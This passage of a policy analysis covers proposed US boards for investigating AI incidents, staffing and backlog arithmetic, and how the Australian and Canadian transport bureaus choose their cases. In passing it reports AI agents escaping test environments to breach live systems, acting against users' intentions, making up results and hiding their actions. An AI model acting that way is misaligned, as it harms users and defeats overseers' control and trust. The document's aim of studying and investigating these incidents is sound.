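The department had drafted its own solution in 2023. CISA's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* would have put the board into law with much the same structure. The board would have up to 20 standing members, split almost evenly between federal officials and outsiders. The outsiders would serve unpaid, in a personal capacity, and would have to sit out any review in which their employer had a financial interest. The Secretary of Homeland Security would appoint all the members, choose the chair from among the officials, and assign the board permanent staff.

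The board would meet if the president ordered it to, if the Secretary thought it necessary, or if two thirds of the members voted for it. After a "significant cyber incident", the Secretary could convene it but would not have to. Once convened, it would have to carry out a review and write a report for the Secretary, who would share all or part of it with the public. This board would fail the publication criterion in the definition of independence used here, and arguably the scope criterion.

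The draft's procedure for subpoenas was cleverer. The chair would first have to ask for the information. If the answer was inadequate, two thirds of the federal members voting could approve a subpoena. Outsiders would take no part in the discussion or the vote. This partly answered Miller's objection about competitors, though he told the senators that an appearance of conflict would remain.

Companies also had a strong reason to answer the first request. Whatever they handed over voluntarily would be exempt from public records laws, nobody could use it as evidence in court, and regulators could not base an enforcement action on it alone. Documents obtained by subpoena would lose these guarantees, so a lawyer would advise a client to cooperate before one arrived. The protection covered only what a company wrote for the board. Litigants could still demand the emails and logs that the company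 already had. Prosecutors could also use the information to pursue a crime connected with the incident, as long as they didn't disclose the submission.

The subpoena power would not have let the board compel a federal agency or its employees to produce anything about their official work, although an agency's poor oversight or slow response might be among the causes of a breach. Without that power, and with officials from CISA, the NSA and the FBI as permanent members, the board would have needed unusual courage to investigate those agencies thoroughly.

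### The end of the board

Congress did not pass the proposal, so the board still depended on an executive order when President Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. Within days the department ended all memberships of its advisory committees, including the board's, saying it wanted to eliminate misuse of resources. The dismissals stopped the review of Salt Typhoon, one of the most serious breaches of US communications in years, before the public had learned anything from it.

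In May four Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Ron Wyden, Richard Blumenthal and Elissa Slotkin, asked the Secretary, Kristi Noem, to reconstitute the board with qualified leaders. The department had emptied the seats without a vote in Congress and could have refilled them without one. A board that the department can disband and restore on its own is poorly placed to investigate the department, or any company on good terms with the White House.

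Congress has not created a successor. In the autumn of 2026, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, members of both parties introduced bills to create one.

### Senator Markey's bill

Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026. He argued that the public was learning about AI-enabled attacks "piecemeal" from companies with little reason to disclose their own failures. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a board that could investigate cases in which AI models escape their test environments and reach live systems on the internet. Its main task would be to conduct "independent and impartial reviews and assessments", a phrase that also appears in the department's 2023 draft, but the board's structure is closer to the NTSB's.

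| | Cyber Safety Review Board | The department's 2023 proposal | Markey's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order | Statute | Statute |
| Members | 15 in early 2024, all with other jobs | Up to 20, about half of them unpaid outsiders | Five, confirmed by the Senate for five-year terms |
| Power to compel evidence | None | Subpoenas approved by the federal members | Subpoenas |
| Staff | A small staff within the department | Permanent staff assigned by the department | Engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts |
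| Publication | All three completed reviews | The Secretary shares all or part of a report | The board must publish its findings and recommendations |

#### Which defects it would fix

The clearest improvement in Markey's bill is in access to evidence. Under it, investigators of the Hugging Face breach could have demanded the records of who approved OpenAI's restart in July. According to ExecutiveGov, the board would examine organisational and systemic factors as well as technical ones. METR and Redwood had to leave most of the organisational factors unexamined.

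This matters because some of the most useful evidence about an AI incident may be about what people decided. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the nonprofit Abundance Institute, told a House committee in December 2026 that the Hugging Face breach and others like it "trace back to human decisions". He said people had designed the test environments, issued the passwords and supervised the runs (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Chilson concluded that the government should use existing law to hold operators responsible. His point is at least as good an argument for an investigator who can compel a company to explain those decisions.

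The bill would also deal with most of what Wheeler disliked. Instead of a panel that included industry executives, there would be five Senate-confirmed members, with no more than three from one party. Their five-year terms suggest full-time jobs like those at the NTSB, although neither of the two accounts of the bill specifies this. The bill should make the full-time requirement explicit, because otherwise the president could nominate a sitting technology executive and the old conflict of interest would return.

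Only Congress could repeal the statute, so a secretary could not close the board with a memo. A hostile president could still leave its seats empty or request no funding for it, as has happened to the CSB.

The board would work separately from regulators and would not assign legal fault or liability, so its inquiries would be safety investigations in the sense used here. But a promise not to assign fault protects witnesses less than a safe space does. An engineer at OpenAI might trust the board not to blame her and still fear that California's attorney general would obtain her interview. The department's 2023 draft contained pages of rules on who could use the information and for what. Markey's bill would need similar rules if the board is to rely on candour as well as subpoenas.

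#### Near misses

The board would examine near misses, which Johnson's account of the bill describes as "narrowly averted" unauthorised hacks by agents. The bill would also set up a voluntary, anonymised system for companies and individuals to report events that might have disrupted critical communications or commerce, or exposed sensitive information.

This would put a reporting system like NASA's and an investigative board like the NTSB in one bill. But unlike NASA, a board with subpoena power would have to convince anonymous reporters that it would not use that power to identify them. The simplest solution might be to give the reporting system to a separate organisation, as the FAA did in 1976.

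The board would also need a way to learn about serious incidents, which was the difficulty in the Services Australia case. Without reliable reports, even a board with excellent powers would mostly investigate incidents the press had already covered, so the bill would work much better alongside one of the bills that make reporting compulsory.

#### A duty or a choice?

Coverage depends most on whether the board must open an investigation when certain criteria are met. Johnson and ExecutiveGov describe the subjects the board would investigate, but neither mentions a threshold above which it would have to investigate. The emphasis on "major" incidents suggests that the board would choose its cases.

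If so, the bill would fix nearly every problem with the old board except the one that arose with SolarWinds. The president explicitly ordered the board to examine that incident, and the board did something else. This is awkward for supporters of mandatory investigation too, because a legal duty could be ignored in the same way unless ignoring it had a consequence. The NTSB's annual list of the accidents it failed to investigate is a modest example of such a consequence, and it would be easy to copy.

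The two accounts give no budget or staff numbers, so it is hard to say how many cases the board could take. The CSB's annual budget of about $14 million would pay for four weeks of OpenAI's ongoing search of its own records. An AI board would not need to repeat that search, but it would need enough computing power and skilled people to check whether the company had done it properly. Specialists in malware and forensics can establish how an agent got into a system, but to explain why the agent tried, the board would also need access to the model and people who understand how models are trained.

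### The incidents outside its scope

Even with ample funding, the board would investigate only some kinds of serious AI incident, because the bill concerns cybersecurity. The board would cover federal civilian systems and other systems, particularly those that support critical infrastructure.

The Hugging Face breach probably falls within that description, because the government counts information technology as a critical infrastructure sector. The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal is a more doubtful case because the system belonged to a foreign government, even though the agent belonged to an American company.

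The visa applications and the false police tip that Anthropic's models sent involved government systems but no obvious attack. The models seem to have filled in forms that anyone could use. Whether that is a cyber incident depends on how the statute defines the term, and a board that wants to avoid a lawsuit over its authority might choose not to investigate such cases.

The chlorine overdose would almost certainly be excluded if it came from a misread sensor, because nobody would have hacked anything, even though the water supply is critical infrastructure. The same goes for a robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus, or a medical system that misses tumours in one group of patients. NHTSA can investigate the robotaxi case, but some of the others have no specialist investigator.

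One such harm came up at the 2024 hearing on the cyber board. Senator Josh Hawley used most of his time to question Miller about a chatbot that had reportedly encouraged a man to kill himself. He asked why the man's widow or a bereaved parent should not be able to sue. The cyber board had no role in that case, and Markey's board would not have one either.

With a narrow scope, investigators could develop expertise in one kind of failure and would have a more manageable number of cases. This scope also covers the kind of incidents that persuaded Congress to take an interest. But there would be a thorough public account of an agent that stole test data and harmed nobody, and perhaps no account of an AI system that killed several people through an ordinary mistake.

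### The rival bills

On 18 November 2026 Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. Like Markey's board, the new board would look for root causes, make recommendations and leave liability to the courts. It would choose which incidents to investigate, with a majority of members having to vote for each investigation. The bill requires published criteria for choosing cases, which Miller had asked for, and regular oversight by Congress.

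The board's weakness is that it would sit within CISA, which helps organisations respond to attacks, wrote part of the federal guidance on AI incidents, and depends on goodwill from technology companies. The board could end up reviewing CISA's own advice. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a companion bill that might help with staffing by creating a pilot programme to bring AI specialists into CISA from universities, national laboratories and private companies. Specialists from AI developers would again raise the question of conflicts of interest.

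Senator Warner, a Virginia Democrat and one of the four who asked for the old board back, has proposed a board with a similar name but a different purpose. His *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would establish an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST, the standards agency. Five federal officials, including the directors of CISA and the NSA, would each choose one or more members, and the Secretary of Commerce would add outside experts, some of them from AI developers. The board would develop ways to test whether a model is dangerous and write best practices for companies, but it would have no duty to investigate incidents. A separate part of the bill comes slightly closer to investigation by having NIST run a voluntary incident database and identify the "causal factors" of each incident when deciding whether to include it. The bill defines a safety incident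 broadly, as any event that materially increases the risk that an AI system will endanger life, health, property or the environment, so both versions of the chlorine story would qualify. But NIST would rely on voluntary submissions and public reports, and would have to consult the developer before publishing anything about a safety incident, so the database would be useful for collecting cases but poor at explaining any that a company did not want to discuss.

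None of the three bills has passed, and like the reporting bills they will lapse if they don't pass by early January 2027. Markey's party, the Democrats, will then have a majority in both chambers, with 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. On the evening of the election, Markey wrote that Democrats would issue a great many subpoenas. To pass a bill, however, they would need four more votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and the president could still veto it.

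Republicans on the House Oversight Committee were sceptical of new rules at the December hearing. Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri asked where existing laws were inadequate, and doubted that a regulation that takes two or three years to write would still suit the technology when it took effect. That doubt applies much less to an investigation board than to a regulator, because a board studies failures that have just happened and doesn't have to predict what AI systems will look like in three years. Some of his colleagues seem to accept the idea of a board already, since the ROOT CAUSE Act has a Republican lead sponsor, though they would house the board somewhere less independent.

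## How staffing sets coverage and backlog

The number of cases an AI investigation board could finish would depend mainly on how many investigators it had and how much work each case took, though subpoenas would help with each case it opened. Simple arithmetic shows how many incidents a given staff can cover and how quickly they fall behind. Australia's and Canada's transport accident investigators publish their caseloads and their rules for choosing cases, so the arithmetic can be checked against their records.

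### Capacity and coverage

A person-day is one person's work for one day. A body's yearly capacity is the number of investigations it can finish in a year:

> capacity = investigators × working days per year ÷ person-days per investigation

A hypothetical AI investigation body has 20 investigators. After holidays, training and other duties, each has 200 days a year for casework, so together they have 4,000 person-days. If the average case takes 100 person-days, they can finish 40 cases a year.

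Coverage can't exceed capacity divided by the number of qualifying incidents. With 60 incidents a year, this body could investigate at most 40 of them, or two thirds. If the law required it to investigate all 60, its backlog would grow by 20 cases a year. After three years the backlog would be 60 cases, or a year and a half's work.

A single bad year can also cause long delays. Suppose a body that can investigate 40 incidents a year receives 60 in one year and 36 in each year after that. The first year leaves 20 cases over, and the body can clear only four of them in each later year, so clearing them all takes five years.

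### Delays below full capacity

A body that can finish 40 cases a year and receives 39 would probably be slow, even though it can finish more cases than it receives. Incidents happen at irregular intervals, and some take much more work to investigate than others. Investigators who run out of cases in a quiet month can't save the unused days for a busy one.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, helps to estimate the delay. Little's law relates the number of open cases to the time each one stays open:

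> average number of open cases = cases opened per year × average years to finish one

The law holds for almost any queue, in whatever order people handle the cases, provided the averages stay steady over a long period and every case eventually closes. Anyone who knows two of the three numbers can work out the third, but they can't use the law to predict the delay from staffing alone.

Predicting the delay takes stronger assumptions. The simplest formula is:

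> mean time to completion, in years = 1 ÷ (capacity − incidents per year)

This time includes both the wait and the investigation. The formula assumes that incidents happen independently of one another at a constant average rate. It also assumes that the whole team works on one case at a time, in order of arrival, and that the work per case follows an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few very long ones. It works only if capacity exceeds the number of incidents. For the hypothetical body, which can finish 40 cases a year, the results are:

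| Incidents a year | Share of capacity used | Mean time to completion | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 90% | 3 months | 9 |
| 38 | 95% | 6 months | 19 |
| 39 | 97.5% | 1 year | 39 |
| 60 | 150% | No stable average | Grows by 20 a year |

When incidents rise from 36 to 39 a year, the average case takes four times as long. At 39 incidents a year, adding two investigators to the original 20 would raise capacity to 44 and cut the mean time from a year to about ten weeks. If one of the 20 resigned instead, capacity would fall to 38 and the queue would grow indefinitely.

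The least realistic assumption is that everyone works on the same case. If each investigator took a separate case, the average case would take six months, plus the wait for an investigator to become free. That wait would average less than two months with 36 incidents a year and more than ten months with 39. The exact times depend on how the team divides its work, but either way the delay rises steeply as spare capacity runs out.

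### Large cases and triage

A single very large case can also create a backlog that an average of 100 person-days doesn't show. Suppose one of the year's 36 incidents is a breach on the scale of the one at Hugging Face and takes 1,500 person-days. The remaining 2,500 are enough for only 25 ordinary cases, so ten of the other 35 have to wait. With room for four extra cases a year, the team would need two and a half years to catch up, provided no other incident that large occurred in the meantime.

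The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigates air, sea and rail accidents. In the year to June 2025, it was working on several large investigations, including those into a floatplane crash off Rottnest Island and a container ship's collision with a tall ship in Fremantle. According to ATSB (2025), these investigations drew heavily on its resources and affected how quickly it finished its work.

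Governments sometimes fund the largest investigations separately. An accident with many casualties might need one-off government money, according to the ATSB's *Occurrence investigation levels*, and Canada's board may ask its Treasury Board for special funding. An AI body without such funding would have to take staff time from its other cases.

Triage is the usual way to cover more incidents with a fixed staff. The hypothetical body could spend 200 person-days on each of the ten most important incidents and 50 on each of 40 others, which would cover 50 incidents instead of 40 with the same 4,000 person-days. If it cut the short inquiries to 40 person-days each, it could cover all 60, but it would have no spare capacity and would therefore be slow.

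Almost any staff can report full coverage if its investigations are short enough. A coverage figure therefore means little without information on how deep the investigations were, which the NTSB provides when it publishes its four classes of investigation.

### How Australia and Canada choose their cases

#### Australia

Operators in Australia must report accidents and many lesser incidents to the ATSB, but the bureau decides which to investigate. Its chief commissioner, Angus Mitchell, said in Australian Aviation's *‘We have to get it right’* that it receives around 18,000 notifications a year. Staff reduce these to about 9,000 separate occurrences, then choose which to investigate based on their resources and where an investigation would bring the most benefit. In 2024–25 the bureau began 64 investigations of individual occurrences, or about one for every 140 occurrences.

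The ATSB says it is "not resourced to investigate every single accident or incident". Its *Investigation prioritisation* lists what staff consider besides their own availability. They ask what an investigation is likely to teach, whether anyone will act on it, how many people died or were seriously injured, and whether the police, a regulator or the industry could credibly investigate instead. They also consider whether the case would be good training for investigators.

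ATSB's *Aviation safety investigation in Australia* gives passenger and medical flights the highest priority for investigation and small drones the lowest. The bureau tries to investigate every fatal accident involving a powered aircraft on the main civil register, but only if it has the resources and expects to learn something.

In rail, the choice of what to investigate also depends on what each state contributes, so identical derailments on either side of a state border could be treated very differently. The bureau receives reports of about 160 rail occurrences a year that it could investigate, according to ATSB's *Rail safety investigation in Australia*. New South Wales and Victoria supply their own investigators, and Queensland pays for a limited number of cases. The other states and territories have made no plans for investigations, according to ATSB (2026), which leaves only the very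 small number of investigations that the federal government funds on the main interstate lines.

The bureau has also been publishing many more "occurrence briefs", short accounts of events that may not justify an investigation. It published nine in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 74 in 2025, according to the ATSB's *Influencing safer transport*. The briefs rely on the first notification and a few follow-up enquiries. They spread lessons with little work but don't establish causes, so counting them as investigations would greatly exaggerate the bureau's coverage.

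#### Canada

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB) covers pipelines as well as air, sea and rail. Under Canadian law, its job is to investigate "selected" occurrences, and TSB's *Policy on Occurrence Classification* (2018) concludes that it has no obligation to investigate them all. The policy sorts occurrences into six classes, including one for foreign investigations that the board only assists. The target times for the other five appear below, beside the averages for 2024–25 from TSB's *2024–25 Departmental Results Report*.

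| Class | Kind of occurrence | What the board produces | Target | Average in 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A series of similar occurrences | A long study, sometimes with recommendations | 730 days | 1,528 days |
| 2 | Grave consequences and a high chance of new lessons | A long report, often with recommendations | 600 days | 925 days |
| 3 | Possibly several deaths, and new lessons quite likely | A report of medium length with findings | 450 days | 683 days |
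| 4 | Possibly deaths, but new lessons unlikely | A short report without findings | 220 days | 305 days |
| 5 | Little chance of new lessons | An entry in a database | 60 days | 43 days |

Even a fatal accident can fall into class 5, and so not get a full investigation, if the board expects to learn almost nothing new from it. According to testimony on openparliament.ca, the board launched short class 4 reports in 2018–19, and these give the public an account of some accidents, mainly involving recreational flights, that it previously would not have investigated at all.

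The policy has safeguards against careless sorting. Managers must record their reasons for every classification and can upgrade a case if new evidence justifies it. They must also brief the board before moving a case from class 2, 3 or 4 down to class 5. An AI body would need rules like these, because the first report of an incident may contain little information about its causes.

### Late despite choosing their cases

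Both bodies can choose which cases to investigate, but both still miss deadlines. The TSB began 43 investigations in 2024–25, compared with 3,222 occurrences reported in 2024. Of the class 1 to 4 investigations it finished, 13% met their target times, against a goal of 60%.

The 13% on-time share probably makes the board look worse than it was. The board finished 55 investigations that year, 12 more than it began, which reduced the number still open to 75. Closing old cases lowered the on-time share because each counts as late in the year it closes. Still, the share had been only 32% and 28% in the two previous years.

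The ATSB also missed its targets. The median short investigation took 8.5 months against a target of six, the median "defined" (mid-level) investigation took 20.5 months against a target of 12, and the median "systemic" investigation took 21.6 months against a target of 18.

A selective body probably keeps opening cases until its investigators are busy, and then has no spare capacity when a large accident happens. The ATSB even made this workload a target, aiming for about two active investigations per available investigator, and averaged 2.1. To work quickly, a body has to turn down cases it could just about fit in, which is hard to explain to the families involved.

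A body can also shrink its backlog by allowing itself more time. According to SBS's *Transport investigations not timely*, the ATSB once aimed to finish 90% of short investigations within four months and 90% of complex ones within 12, but an auditor-general's report found that it had missed both targets for eight years. By 2024–25, the target for short investigations was a median of six months. For 2026–27, the ATSB plans to finish 65% of all investigations within 18 months. The new target may be more realistic, but meeting it would not show that the ATSB had become faster.

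Investigating bodies that choose their cases can absorb budget cuts without breaking the law. Canada's Transportation Safety Board (TSB) plans to spend C$690,433 less in 2026–27 and C$1.4 million less in 2028–29, with about five fewer staff by then, according to its *Transportation Safety Board of Canada 2026-27 Departmental Plan*. Its chair, Yoan Marier, told members of Parliament that the cuts "do not compromise our mandate", as recorded in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #28 for Government Operations and Estimates*. That is true almost by definition, since the mandate covers only the cases the board selects. If the board had to investigate every case, a cut that reduced its output would leave a measurable shortfall.

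### Testing the arithmetic

The table compares these two bodies with the four whose records are set out in earlier sections.

| Body | What it must investigate | Staff | Cases a year | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB, aviation | Every civil accident | 118 | 1,185 opened in the US | About a year on average across the whole board |
| CSB | Every chemical release that causes death, serious injury or substantial damage | Just over 40 | A few of the worst accidents | Several years for the oldest cases in its former backlog |
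| MNSI | Every qualifying case, if the family consents | Investigators with clinical advisers | 618 opened, 613 finished | 72% within seven months |
| NHTSA, defects | Only what it selects | 390 in all vehicle safety work | About 40 opened | 33 of 35 audited cases late |
| ATSB | Only what it selects | About 45 available investigators | 64 opened, 67 finished | Medians of 8.5 to 21.6 months, depending on depth |
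| TSB | Only what it selects | 179 in its investigation programme | 43 opened, 55 finished | Averages of 305 to 925 days for classes 2 to 4 |

The table shows no simple link between a broad duty to investigate and long delays. MNSI has to investigate every qualifying case and still comes closest to finishing on time, but its cases are similar and it has kept its reports short. The two transport bodies with the most freedom to choose their cases have long delays, partly because they choose difficult ones.

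Little's law fits the Australian figures well. The ATSB had an average of 95.4 investigations open and finished 67 in a year, which implies that each took about 17 months on average. Weighting the median durations for its three levels of investigation by the number of cases at each level gives 14 months. The two results are consistent, because a few very long cases usually pull an average above the median.

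The formula predicts delays poorly. The ATSB finished three more investigations than it opened, and treating that difference as its spare capacity gives a mean time of only four months. One reason for the error is that the number of finished cases is a poor measure of capacity, since staff may have had room for more or may have rushed. Another is that each investigator works on about two cases at once, so every case takes longer. The formula is useful for showing how quickly delays grow as an investigating body nears capacity, but it is too inaccurate for giving families a completion date.

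ATSB's *Question on notice no. 183* (2025), an answer to a senator, gives a longer record of the bureau's work. The bureau finished 159 aviation investigations in 2014, in an average of about 204 days, and 51 in 2021, in an average of about 508 days. Little's law implies that about 89 aviation cases were open at a time in 2014 and 71 in 2021. Open cases fell by a fifth while completed cases fell by two thirds, so probably either each case was taking much more work or fewer people were available to do it.

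Some of the change was deliberate. SBS reported that Greg Hood, an earlier chief commissioner, said limited resources would force the bureau to investigate fewer non-fatal accidents. The bureau also warns against simple comparisons between years, because investigators now have far more data to analyse and aircraft have become more complex. AI investigators would face similar pressures, so a plan that assumes 100 person-days per case could be out of date within a few years.

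Sometimes outsiders can't measure a backlog. Gajara (2026) reported in February that India's air accident bureau had finished only 23% of its recent cases, and that nine investigations it had begun between 2023 and 2025 seemed to be missing from its public database.

#### How much work a case takes

At 200 working days per person per year, the NTSB's aviation office has about 20 person-days for each domestic case it opens, while the ATSB has about 135 for each investigation it finishes and the TSB has about 650. These figures overstate the time spent on each case because staff have other duties. The TSB's staff, for example, also have to classify more than 3,000 occurrences a year, and they visited 60 sites in 2024–25. But most of the NTSB's cases are short and routine, and the other two bodies mostly don't investigate such cases.

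With 4,000 person-days, the hypothetical AI body could finish 200 cases a year at the NTSB's average number of person-days per case, about 30 at the ATSB's and six at the TSB's. Its capacity therefore depends far more on how deeply it investigates each case than on whether it hires five or ten extra people.

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach gives a rough idea of how much staff time an AI case needs. Three people worked on it for four weeks, or about 60 person-days if they did nothing else, and AI agents did most of the reading. METR has described a much fuller inquiry, in which outsiders would run the models, interview staff and search the training data for the origin of the behaviour. To be still more thorough, they could remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's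 *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A hundred person-days seems reasonable for an AI case of moderate depth but too few for a full investigation. Better AI tools may reduce the human work, as Canada's board hopes they will in its own investigations, but people would still have to check the results.

### How many AI incidents there are

Nobody knows how many AI incidents a year would qualify for investigation. The largest public count comes from the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which uses software to find cases in news reports. In early December 2026 it listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. One of the newest entries, dated 2 December, was a Dutch company's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of training ChatGPT on its product database. An accident investigator could add little to what a court will establish in that dispute.

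The monitor's count also depends on how much journalists write about AI. The count rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). But the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so some of the increase may reflect more coverage. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sensibly uses the data to study how attention shifts between topics such as child safety and cyberattacks.

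The AI Incident Database, whose editors review submissions, is much smaller. It added 148 incidents from May through July 2026 (Atherton, 2026), a pace of about 590 a year. This isn't a rate of new incidents either, because the editors sometimes work through old news stories or collect many cases of one kind. This batch included a cluster from Kosovo and a number of incidents involving autonomous vehicles.

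METR's count is smaller still but closer to what an AI investigation board might want to examine. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some, agents escaped from test environments or made up results. METR's running list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), includes 25 cases in which an agent both knowingly exceeded its task and tried to hide something, and five in which an agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. The 44 incidents in the first report are not a year's total, and many would probably fall below a legal threshold based on harm.

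All these counts also miss incidents that companies don't disclose. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit, told Bloomberg Government that the government usually learns of AI failures from the media. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, thinks companies are often in the best position to record incidents but fear that a frank account of harm will end up in court. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) adds that governments still lack the means to collect and analyse such data on a large scale. The public only learned that OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times because California's attorney general was investigating the company.

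A duty to report would probably uncover many more cases. NASA's aviation reporting system received about 24 times as many reports in 2023 as in fiscal 1981. A body investigating AI incidents that is staffed for today's number of reports could soon be too small.

### How the threshold changes the workload

The number of investigators a body needs is the number of incidents times the person-days for each, divided by 200. The table applies this formula to several possible caseloads, using the average person-days per incident at the three transport bodies. The first row uses an invented caseload for a law that covers only the most serious events. The other rows use existing counts, treating each as the number of qualifying incidents in a year.

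| Incidents a year | 20 person-days each (NTSB aviation) | 135 each (ATSB) | 650 each (TSB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, under a very high threshold | 1 investigator | 4 | 17 |
| 44, METR's documented agent incidents | 5 | 30 | 143 |
| 590, the AI Incident Database's recent pace | 59 | About 400 | About 1,900 |
| 1,400, US crashes with an automated driving system in use, at January 2026's rate | 140 | 945 | 4,550 |

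These estimates assume no spare capacity, so an actual investigating body would need somewhat more people to avoid long delays. The estimates range from one investigator to several thousand. Investigating every automated vehicle crash as thoroughly as the NTSB does on average would take 140 people, more than four times the staff of its road office.

California's threshold is close to the top row. If even the Hugging Face breach falls below it, a team that investigated only "critical safety incidents" might have very little to do. The FRONTIER Act would remove the injury requirement for loss of control of a model, which could abruptly increase the caseload. If all of OpenAI's 80 or more cases qualified, that one company's cases would occupy 40 investigators for a year, at 100 person-days per case.

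It is harder to estimate how many incidents would meet the EU's definition. Its harm requirement excludes most of METR's cases, but breaches of fundamental rights also count, and these could be common wherever employers or public offices use AI to make decisions about people. No reporting figures exist yet for high-risk systems.

The Future Society has proposed a threshold between these extremes. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and could report near misses voluntarily. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would burden companies and might not produce useful information. He would concentrate on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. H.R. 9333, a House bill from June 2026, would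 define everything from hazards to catastrophes. McGregor expects its terms and thresholds to require a difficult political compromise.

The workload also depends on how the law counts repeated failures. If the same dosing software caused poisonings in nine towns, nine separate investigations of 100 person-days each would take 900 person-days. One team studying all nine could examine the shared software once and spend a few days on each town. Canada's class 1 investigations allow this, but those its board finished in 2024–25 took more than four years on average, during which an AI developer could release several new models.

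## Should every serious AI incident be investigated?

Few people ask for an outside investigation of every serious AI incident. GovAI wants one for "sufficiently serious" incidents and near misses. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal investigator, but one that opens cases "only upon clear triggers", according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026). A universal duty is still worth testing, because every narrower rule leaves out some incidents that people will later wish someone had investigated. The argument for it has four premises:

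- a serious incident holds lessons that an incident report alone will not bring out;
- the company involved has reasons not to look for those lessons, or not to share them;
- if officials can choose their cases, political or commercial pressure will decide which ones they drop;
- the people harmed, and the public, have a right to an explanation.

If all four are true, an outside body should investigate every serious incident, with no power to decline.

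Suppose three incidents reach an investigating body in the same month. A man died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, and his family believes the chatbot encouraged him. An AI agent that was asked to compare suppliers' prices broke into one supplier's server and copied a price list, causing about $2,000 of damage. Over two years, a state's benefits system wrongly stopped payments to 4,000 people, most of them disabled. They lost about $3,000 each, but no single decision looked unusual.

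### Lessons from airlines and hospitals

The most relevant research on whether investigations prevent later accidents comes from airlines. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 310 US airlines that had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. They read the NTSB's report on each one, sorted its causes into 23 categories, and scored how varied the causes were:

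> diversity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the causes that fall into category i. An accident with one cause scores 0, and one with four causes in four different categories scores 1.39. The researchers then tested whether an airline's scores over the previous three years predicted its later rate of accidents and incidents, allowing for the airline's size, age and profits, and for the number and severity of its earlier accidents.

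Airlines whose earlier accidents had more varied causes later had fewer accidents. The average rate was 4.07 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within each accident was associated with a rate 0.88 lower, and the same increase in variety across all of an airline's accidents with a rate 1.66 lower.

One airline executive told the researchers about an accident in which a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. Within a year, a maintenance crew at the same airline forgot to replace the covers on an aircraft's engines, which lost their oil in flight. The two cases seemed unrelated until the airline investigated further and found that everyone had been hurrying because its culture emphasized on-time departures.

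Airlines learned much less from repeated accidents with the same cause. Having more accidents with a particular cause did not reduce an airline's later accidents with that cause, except among accidents with a single cause. This supports a common objection to requiring an investigation of every serious incident, that the tenth investigation of the same failure is mostly wasted effort. But an investigator can't be sure that an incident is a repeat before looking at its causes, and a quick sort by type would have put the airline's two accidents in different categories.

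The study is seriously limited as evidence for investigating every incident, because the NTSB had reported on every accident in it, leaving no uninvestigated accidents for comparison. It suggests which investigated accidents airlines learned most from, but not how much they would have learned without the NTSB. Airlines whose accidents had more varied causes also tended to have had more accidents, so the effects of variety and number are hard to separate. The benefit appeared mainly at airlines that flew few types of aircraft. Those with mixed fleets seemed to learn from other airlines' experience and from better technology. If a large AI developer with many products is more like the airlines with mixed fleets, it may learn more from published accounts of its competitors' failures than from its own failures.

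The evidence from hospitals is more discouraging. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 11 studies covering 2,818 internal investigations at 171 hospitals. Most of the studies described root cause analysis. Of the 4,579 recommendations that the reviewers could categorise, they rated only 223 (about 5%) as strong, meaning that they change the system, for example by standardising equipment or making a mistake physically impossible. Most of the others were meant to change how individuals behaved. The reviewers found little evidence that the investigations had made care safer.

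Some errors have certainly kept happening despite many analyses. *Prioritising recommendations following analyses of adverse events in healthcare* reports 124 cases of surgery on the wrong site in the UK in the year to March 2015, and an estimated 1,300 to 2,700 a year in the United States. Nobody knows whether there would have been more without the analyses.

These hospitals investigated their own incidents, so their record is at least as good an argument against leaving investigations to the organisation involved. The pooled figures are also heavily influenced by a single Brazilian hospital, which supplied 1,316 of the investigations.

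The hospital studies are better evidence for another objection, that a fixed duty to investigate with a fixed staff produces shallow reports. Four of the studies recorded the time spent, which ranged from 3 to 90 hours per investigation. Three hours is enough to establish that a nurse gave the wrong drug, but probably not why the two bottles looked alike. By contrast, the NTSB assigned 50 to 60 people, roughly an eighth of its employees, to the midair collision near Washington, according to FedScoop. GAO has warned that the board's duty to investigate every aviation accident may take staff from other kinds of transport where the safety stakes are high.

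A legislature could answer this objection by setting a minimum depth for investigations in the statute. An understaffed body would then fall behind instead of writing thin reports, and legislators would see from the backlog that the duty to investigate requires more staff. But they might respond by lowering the minimum.

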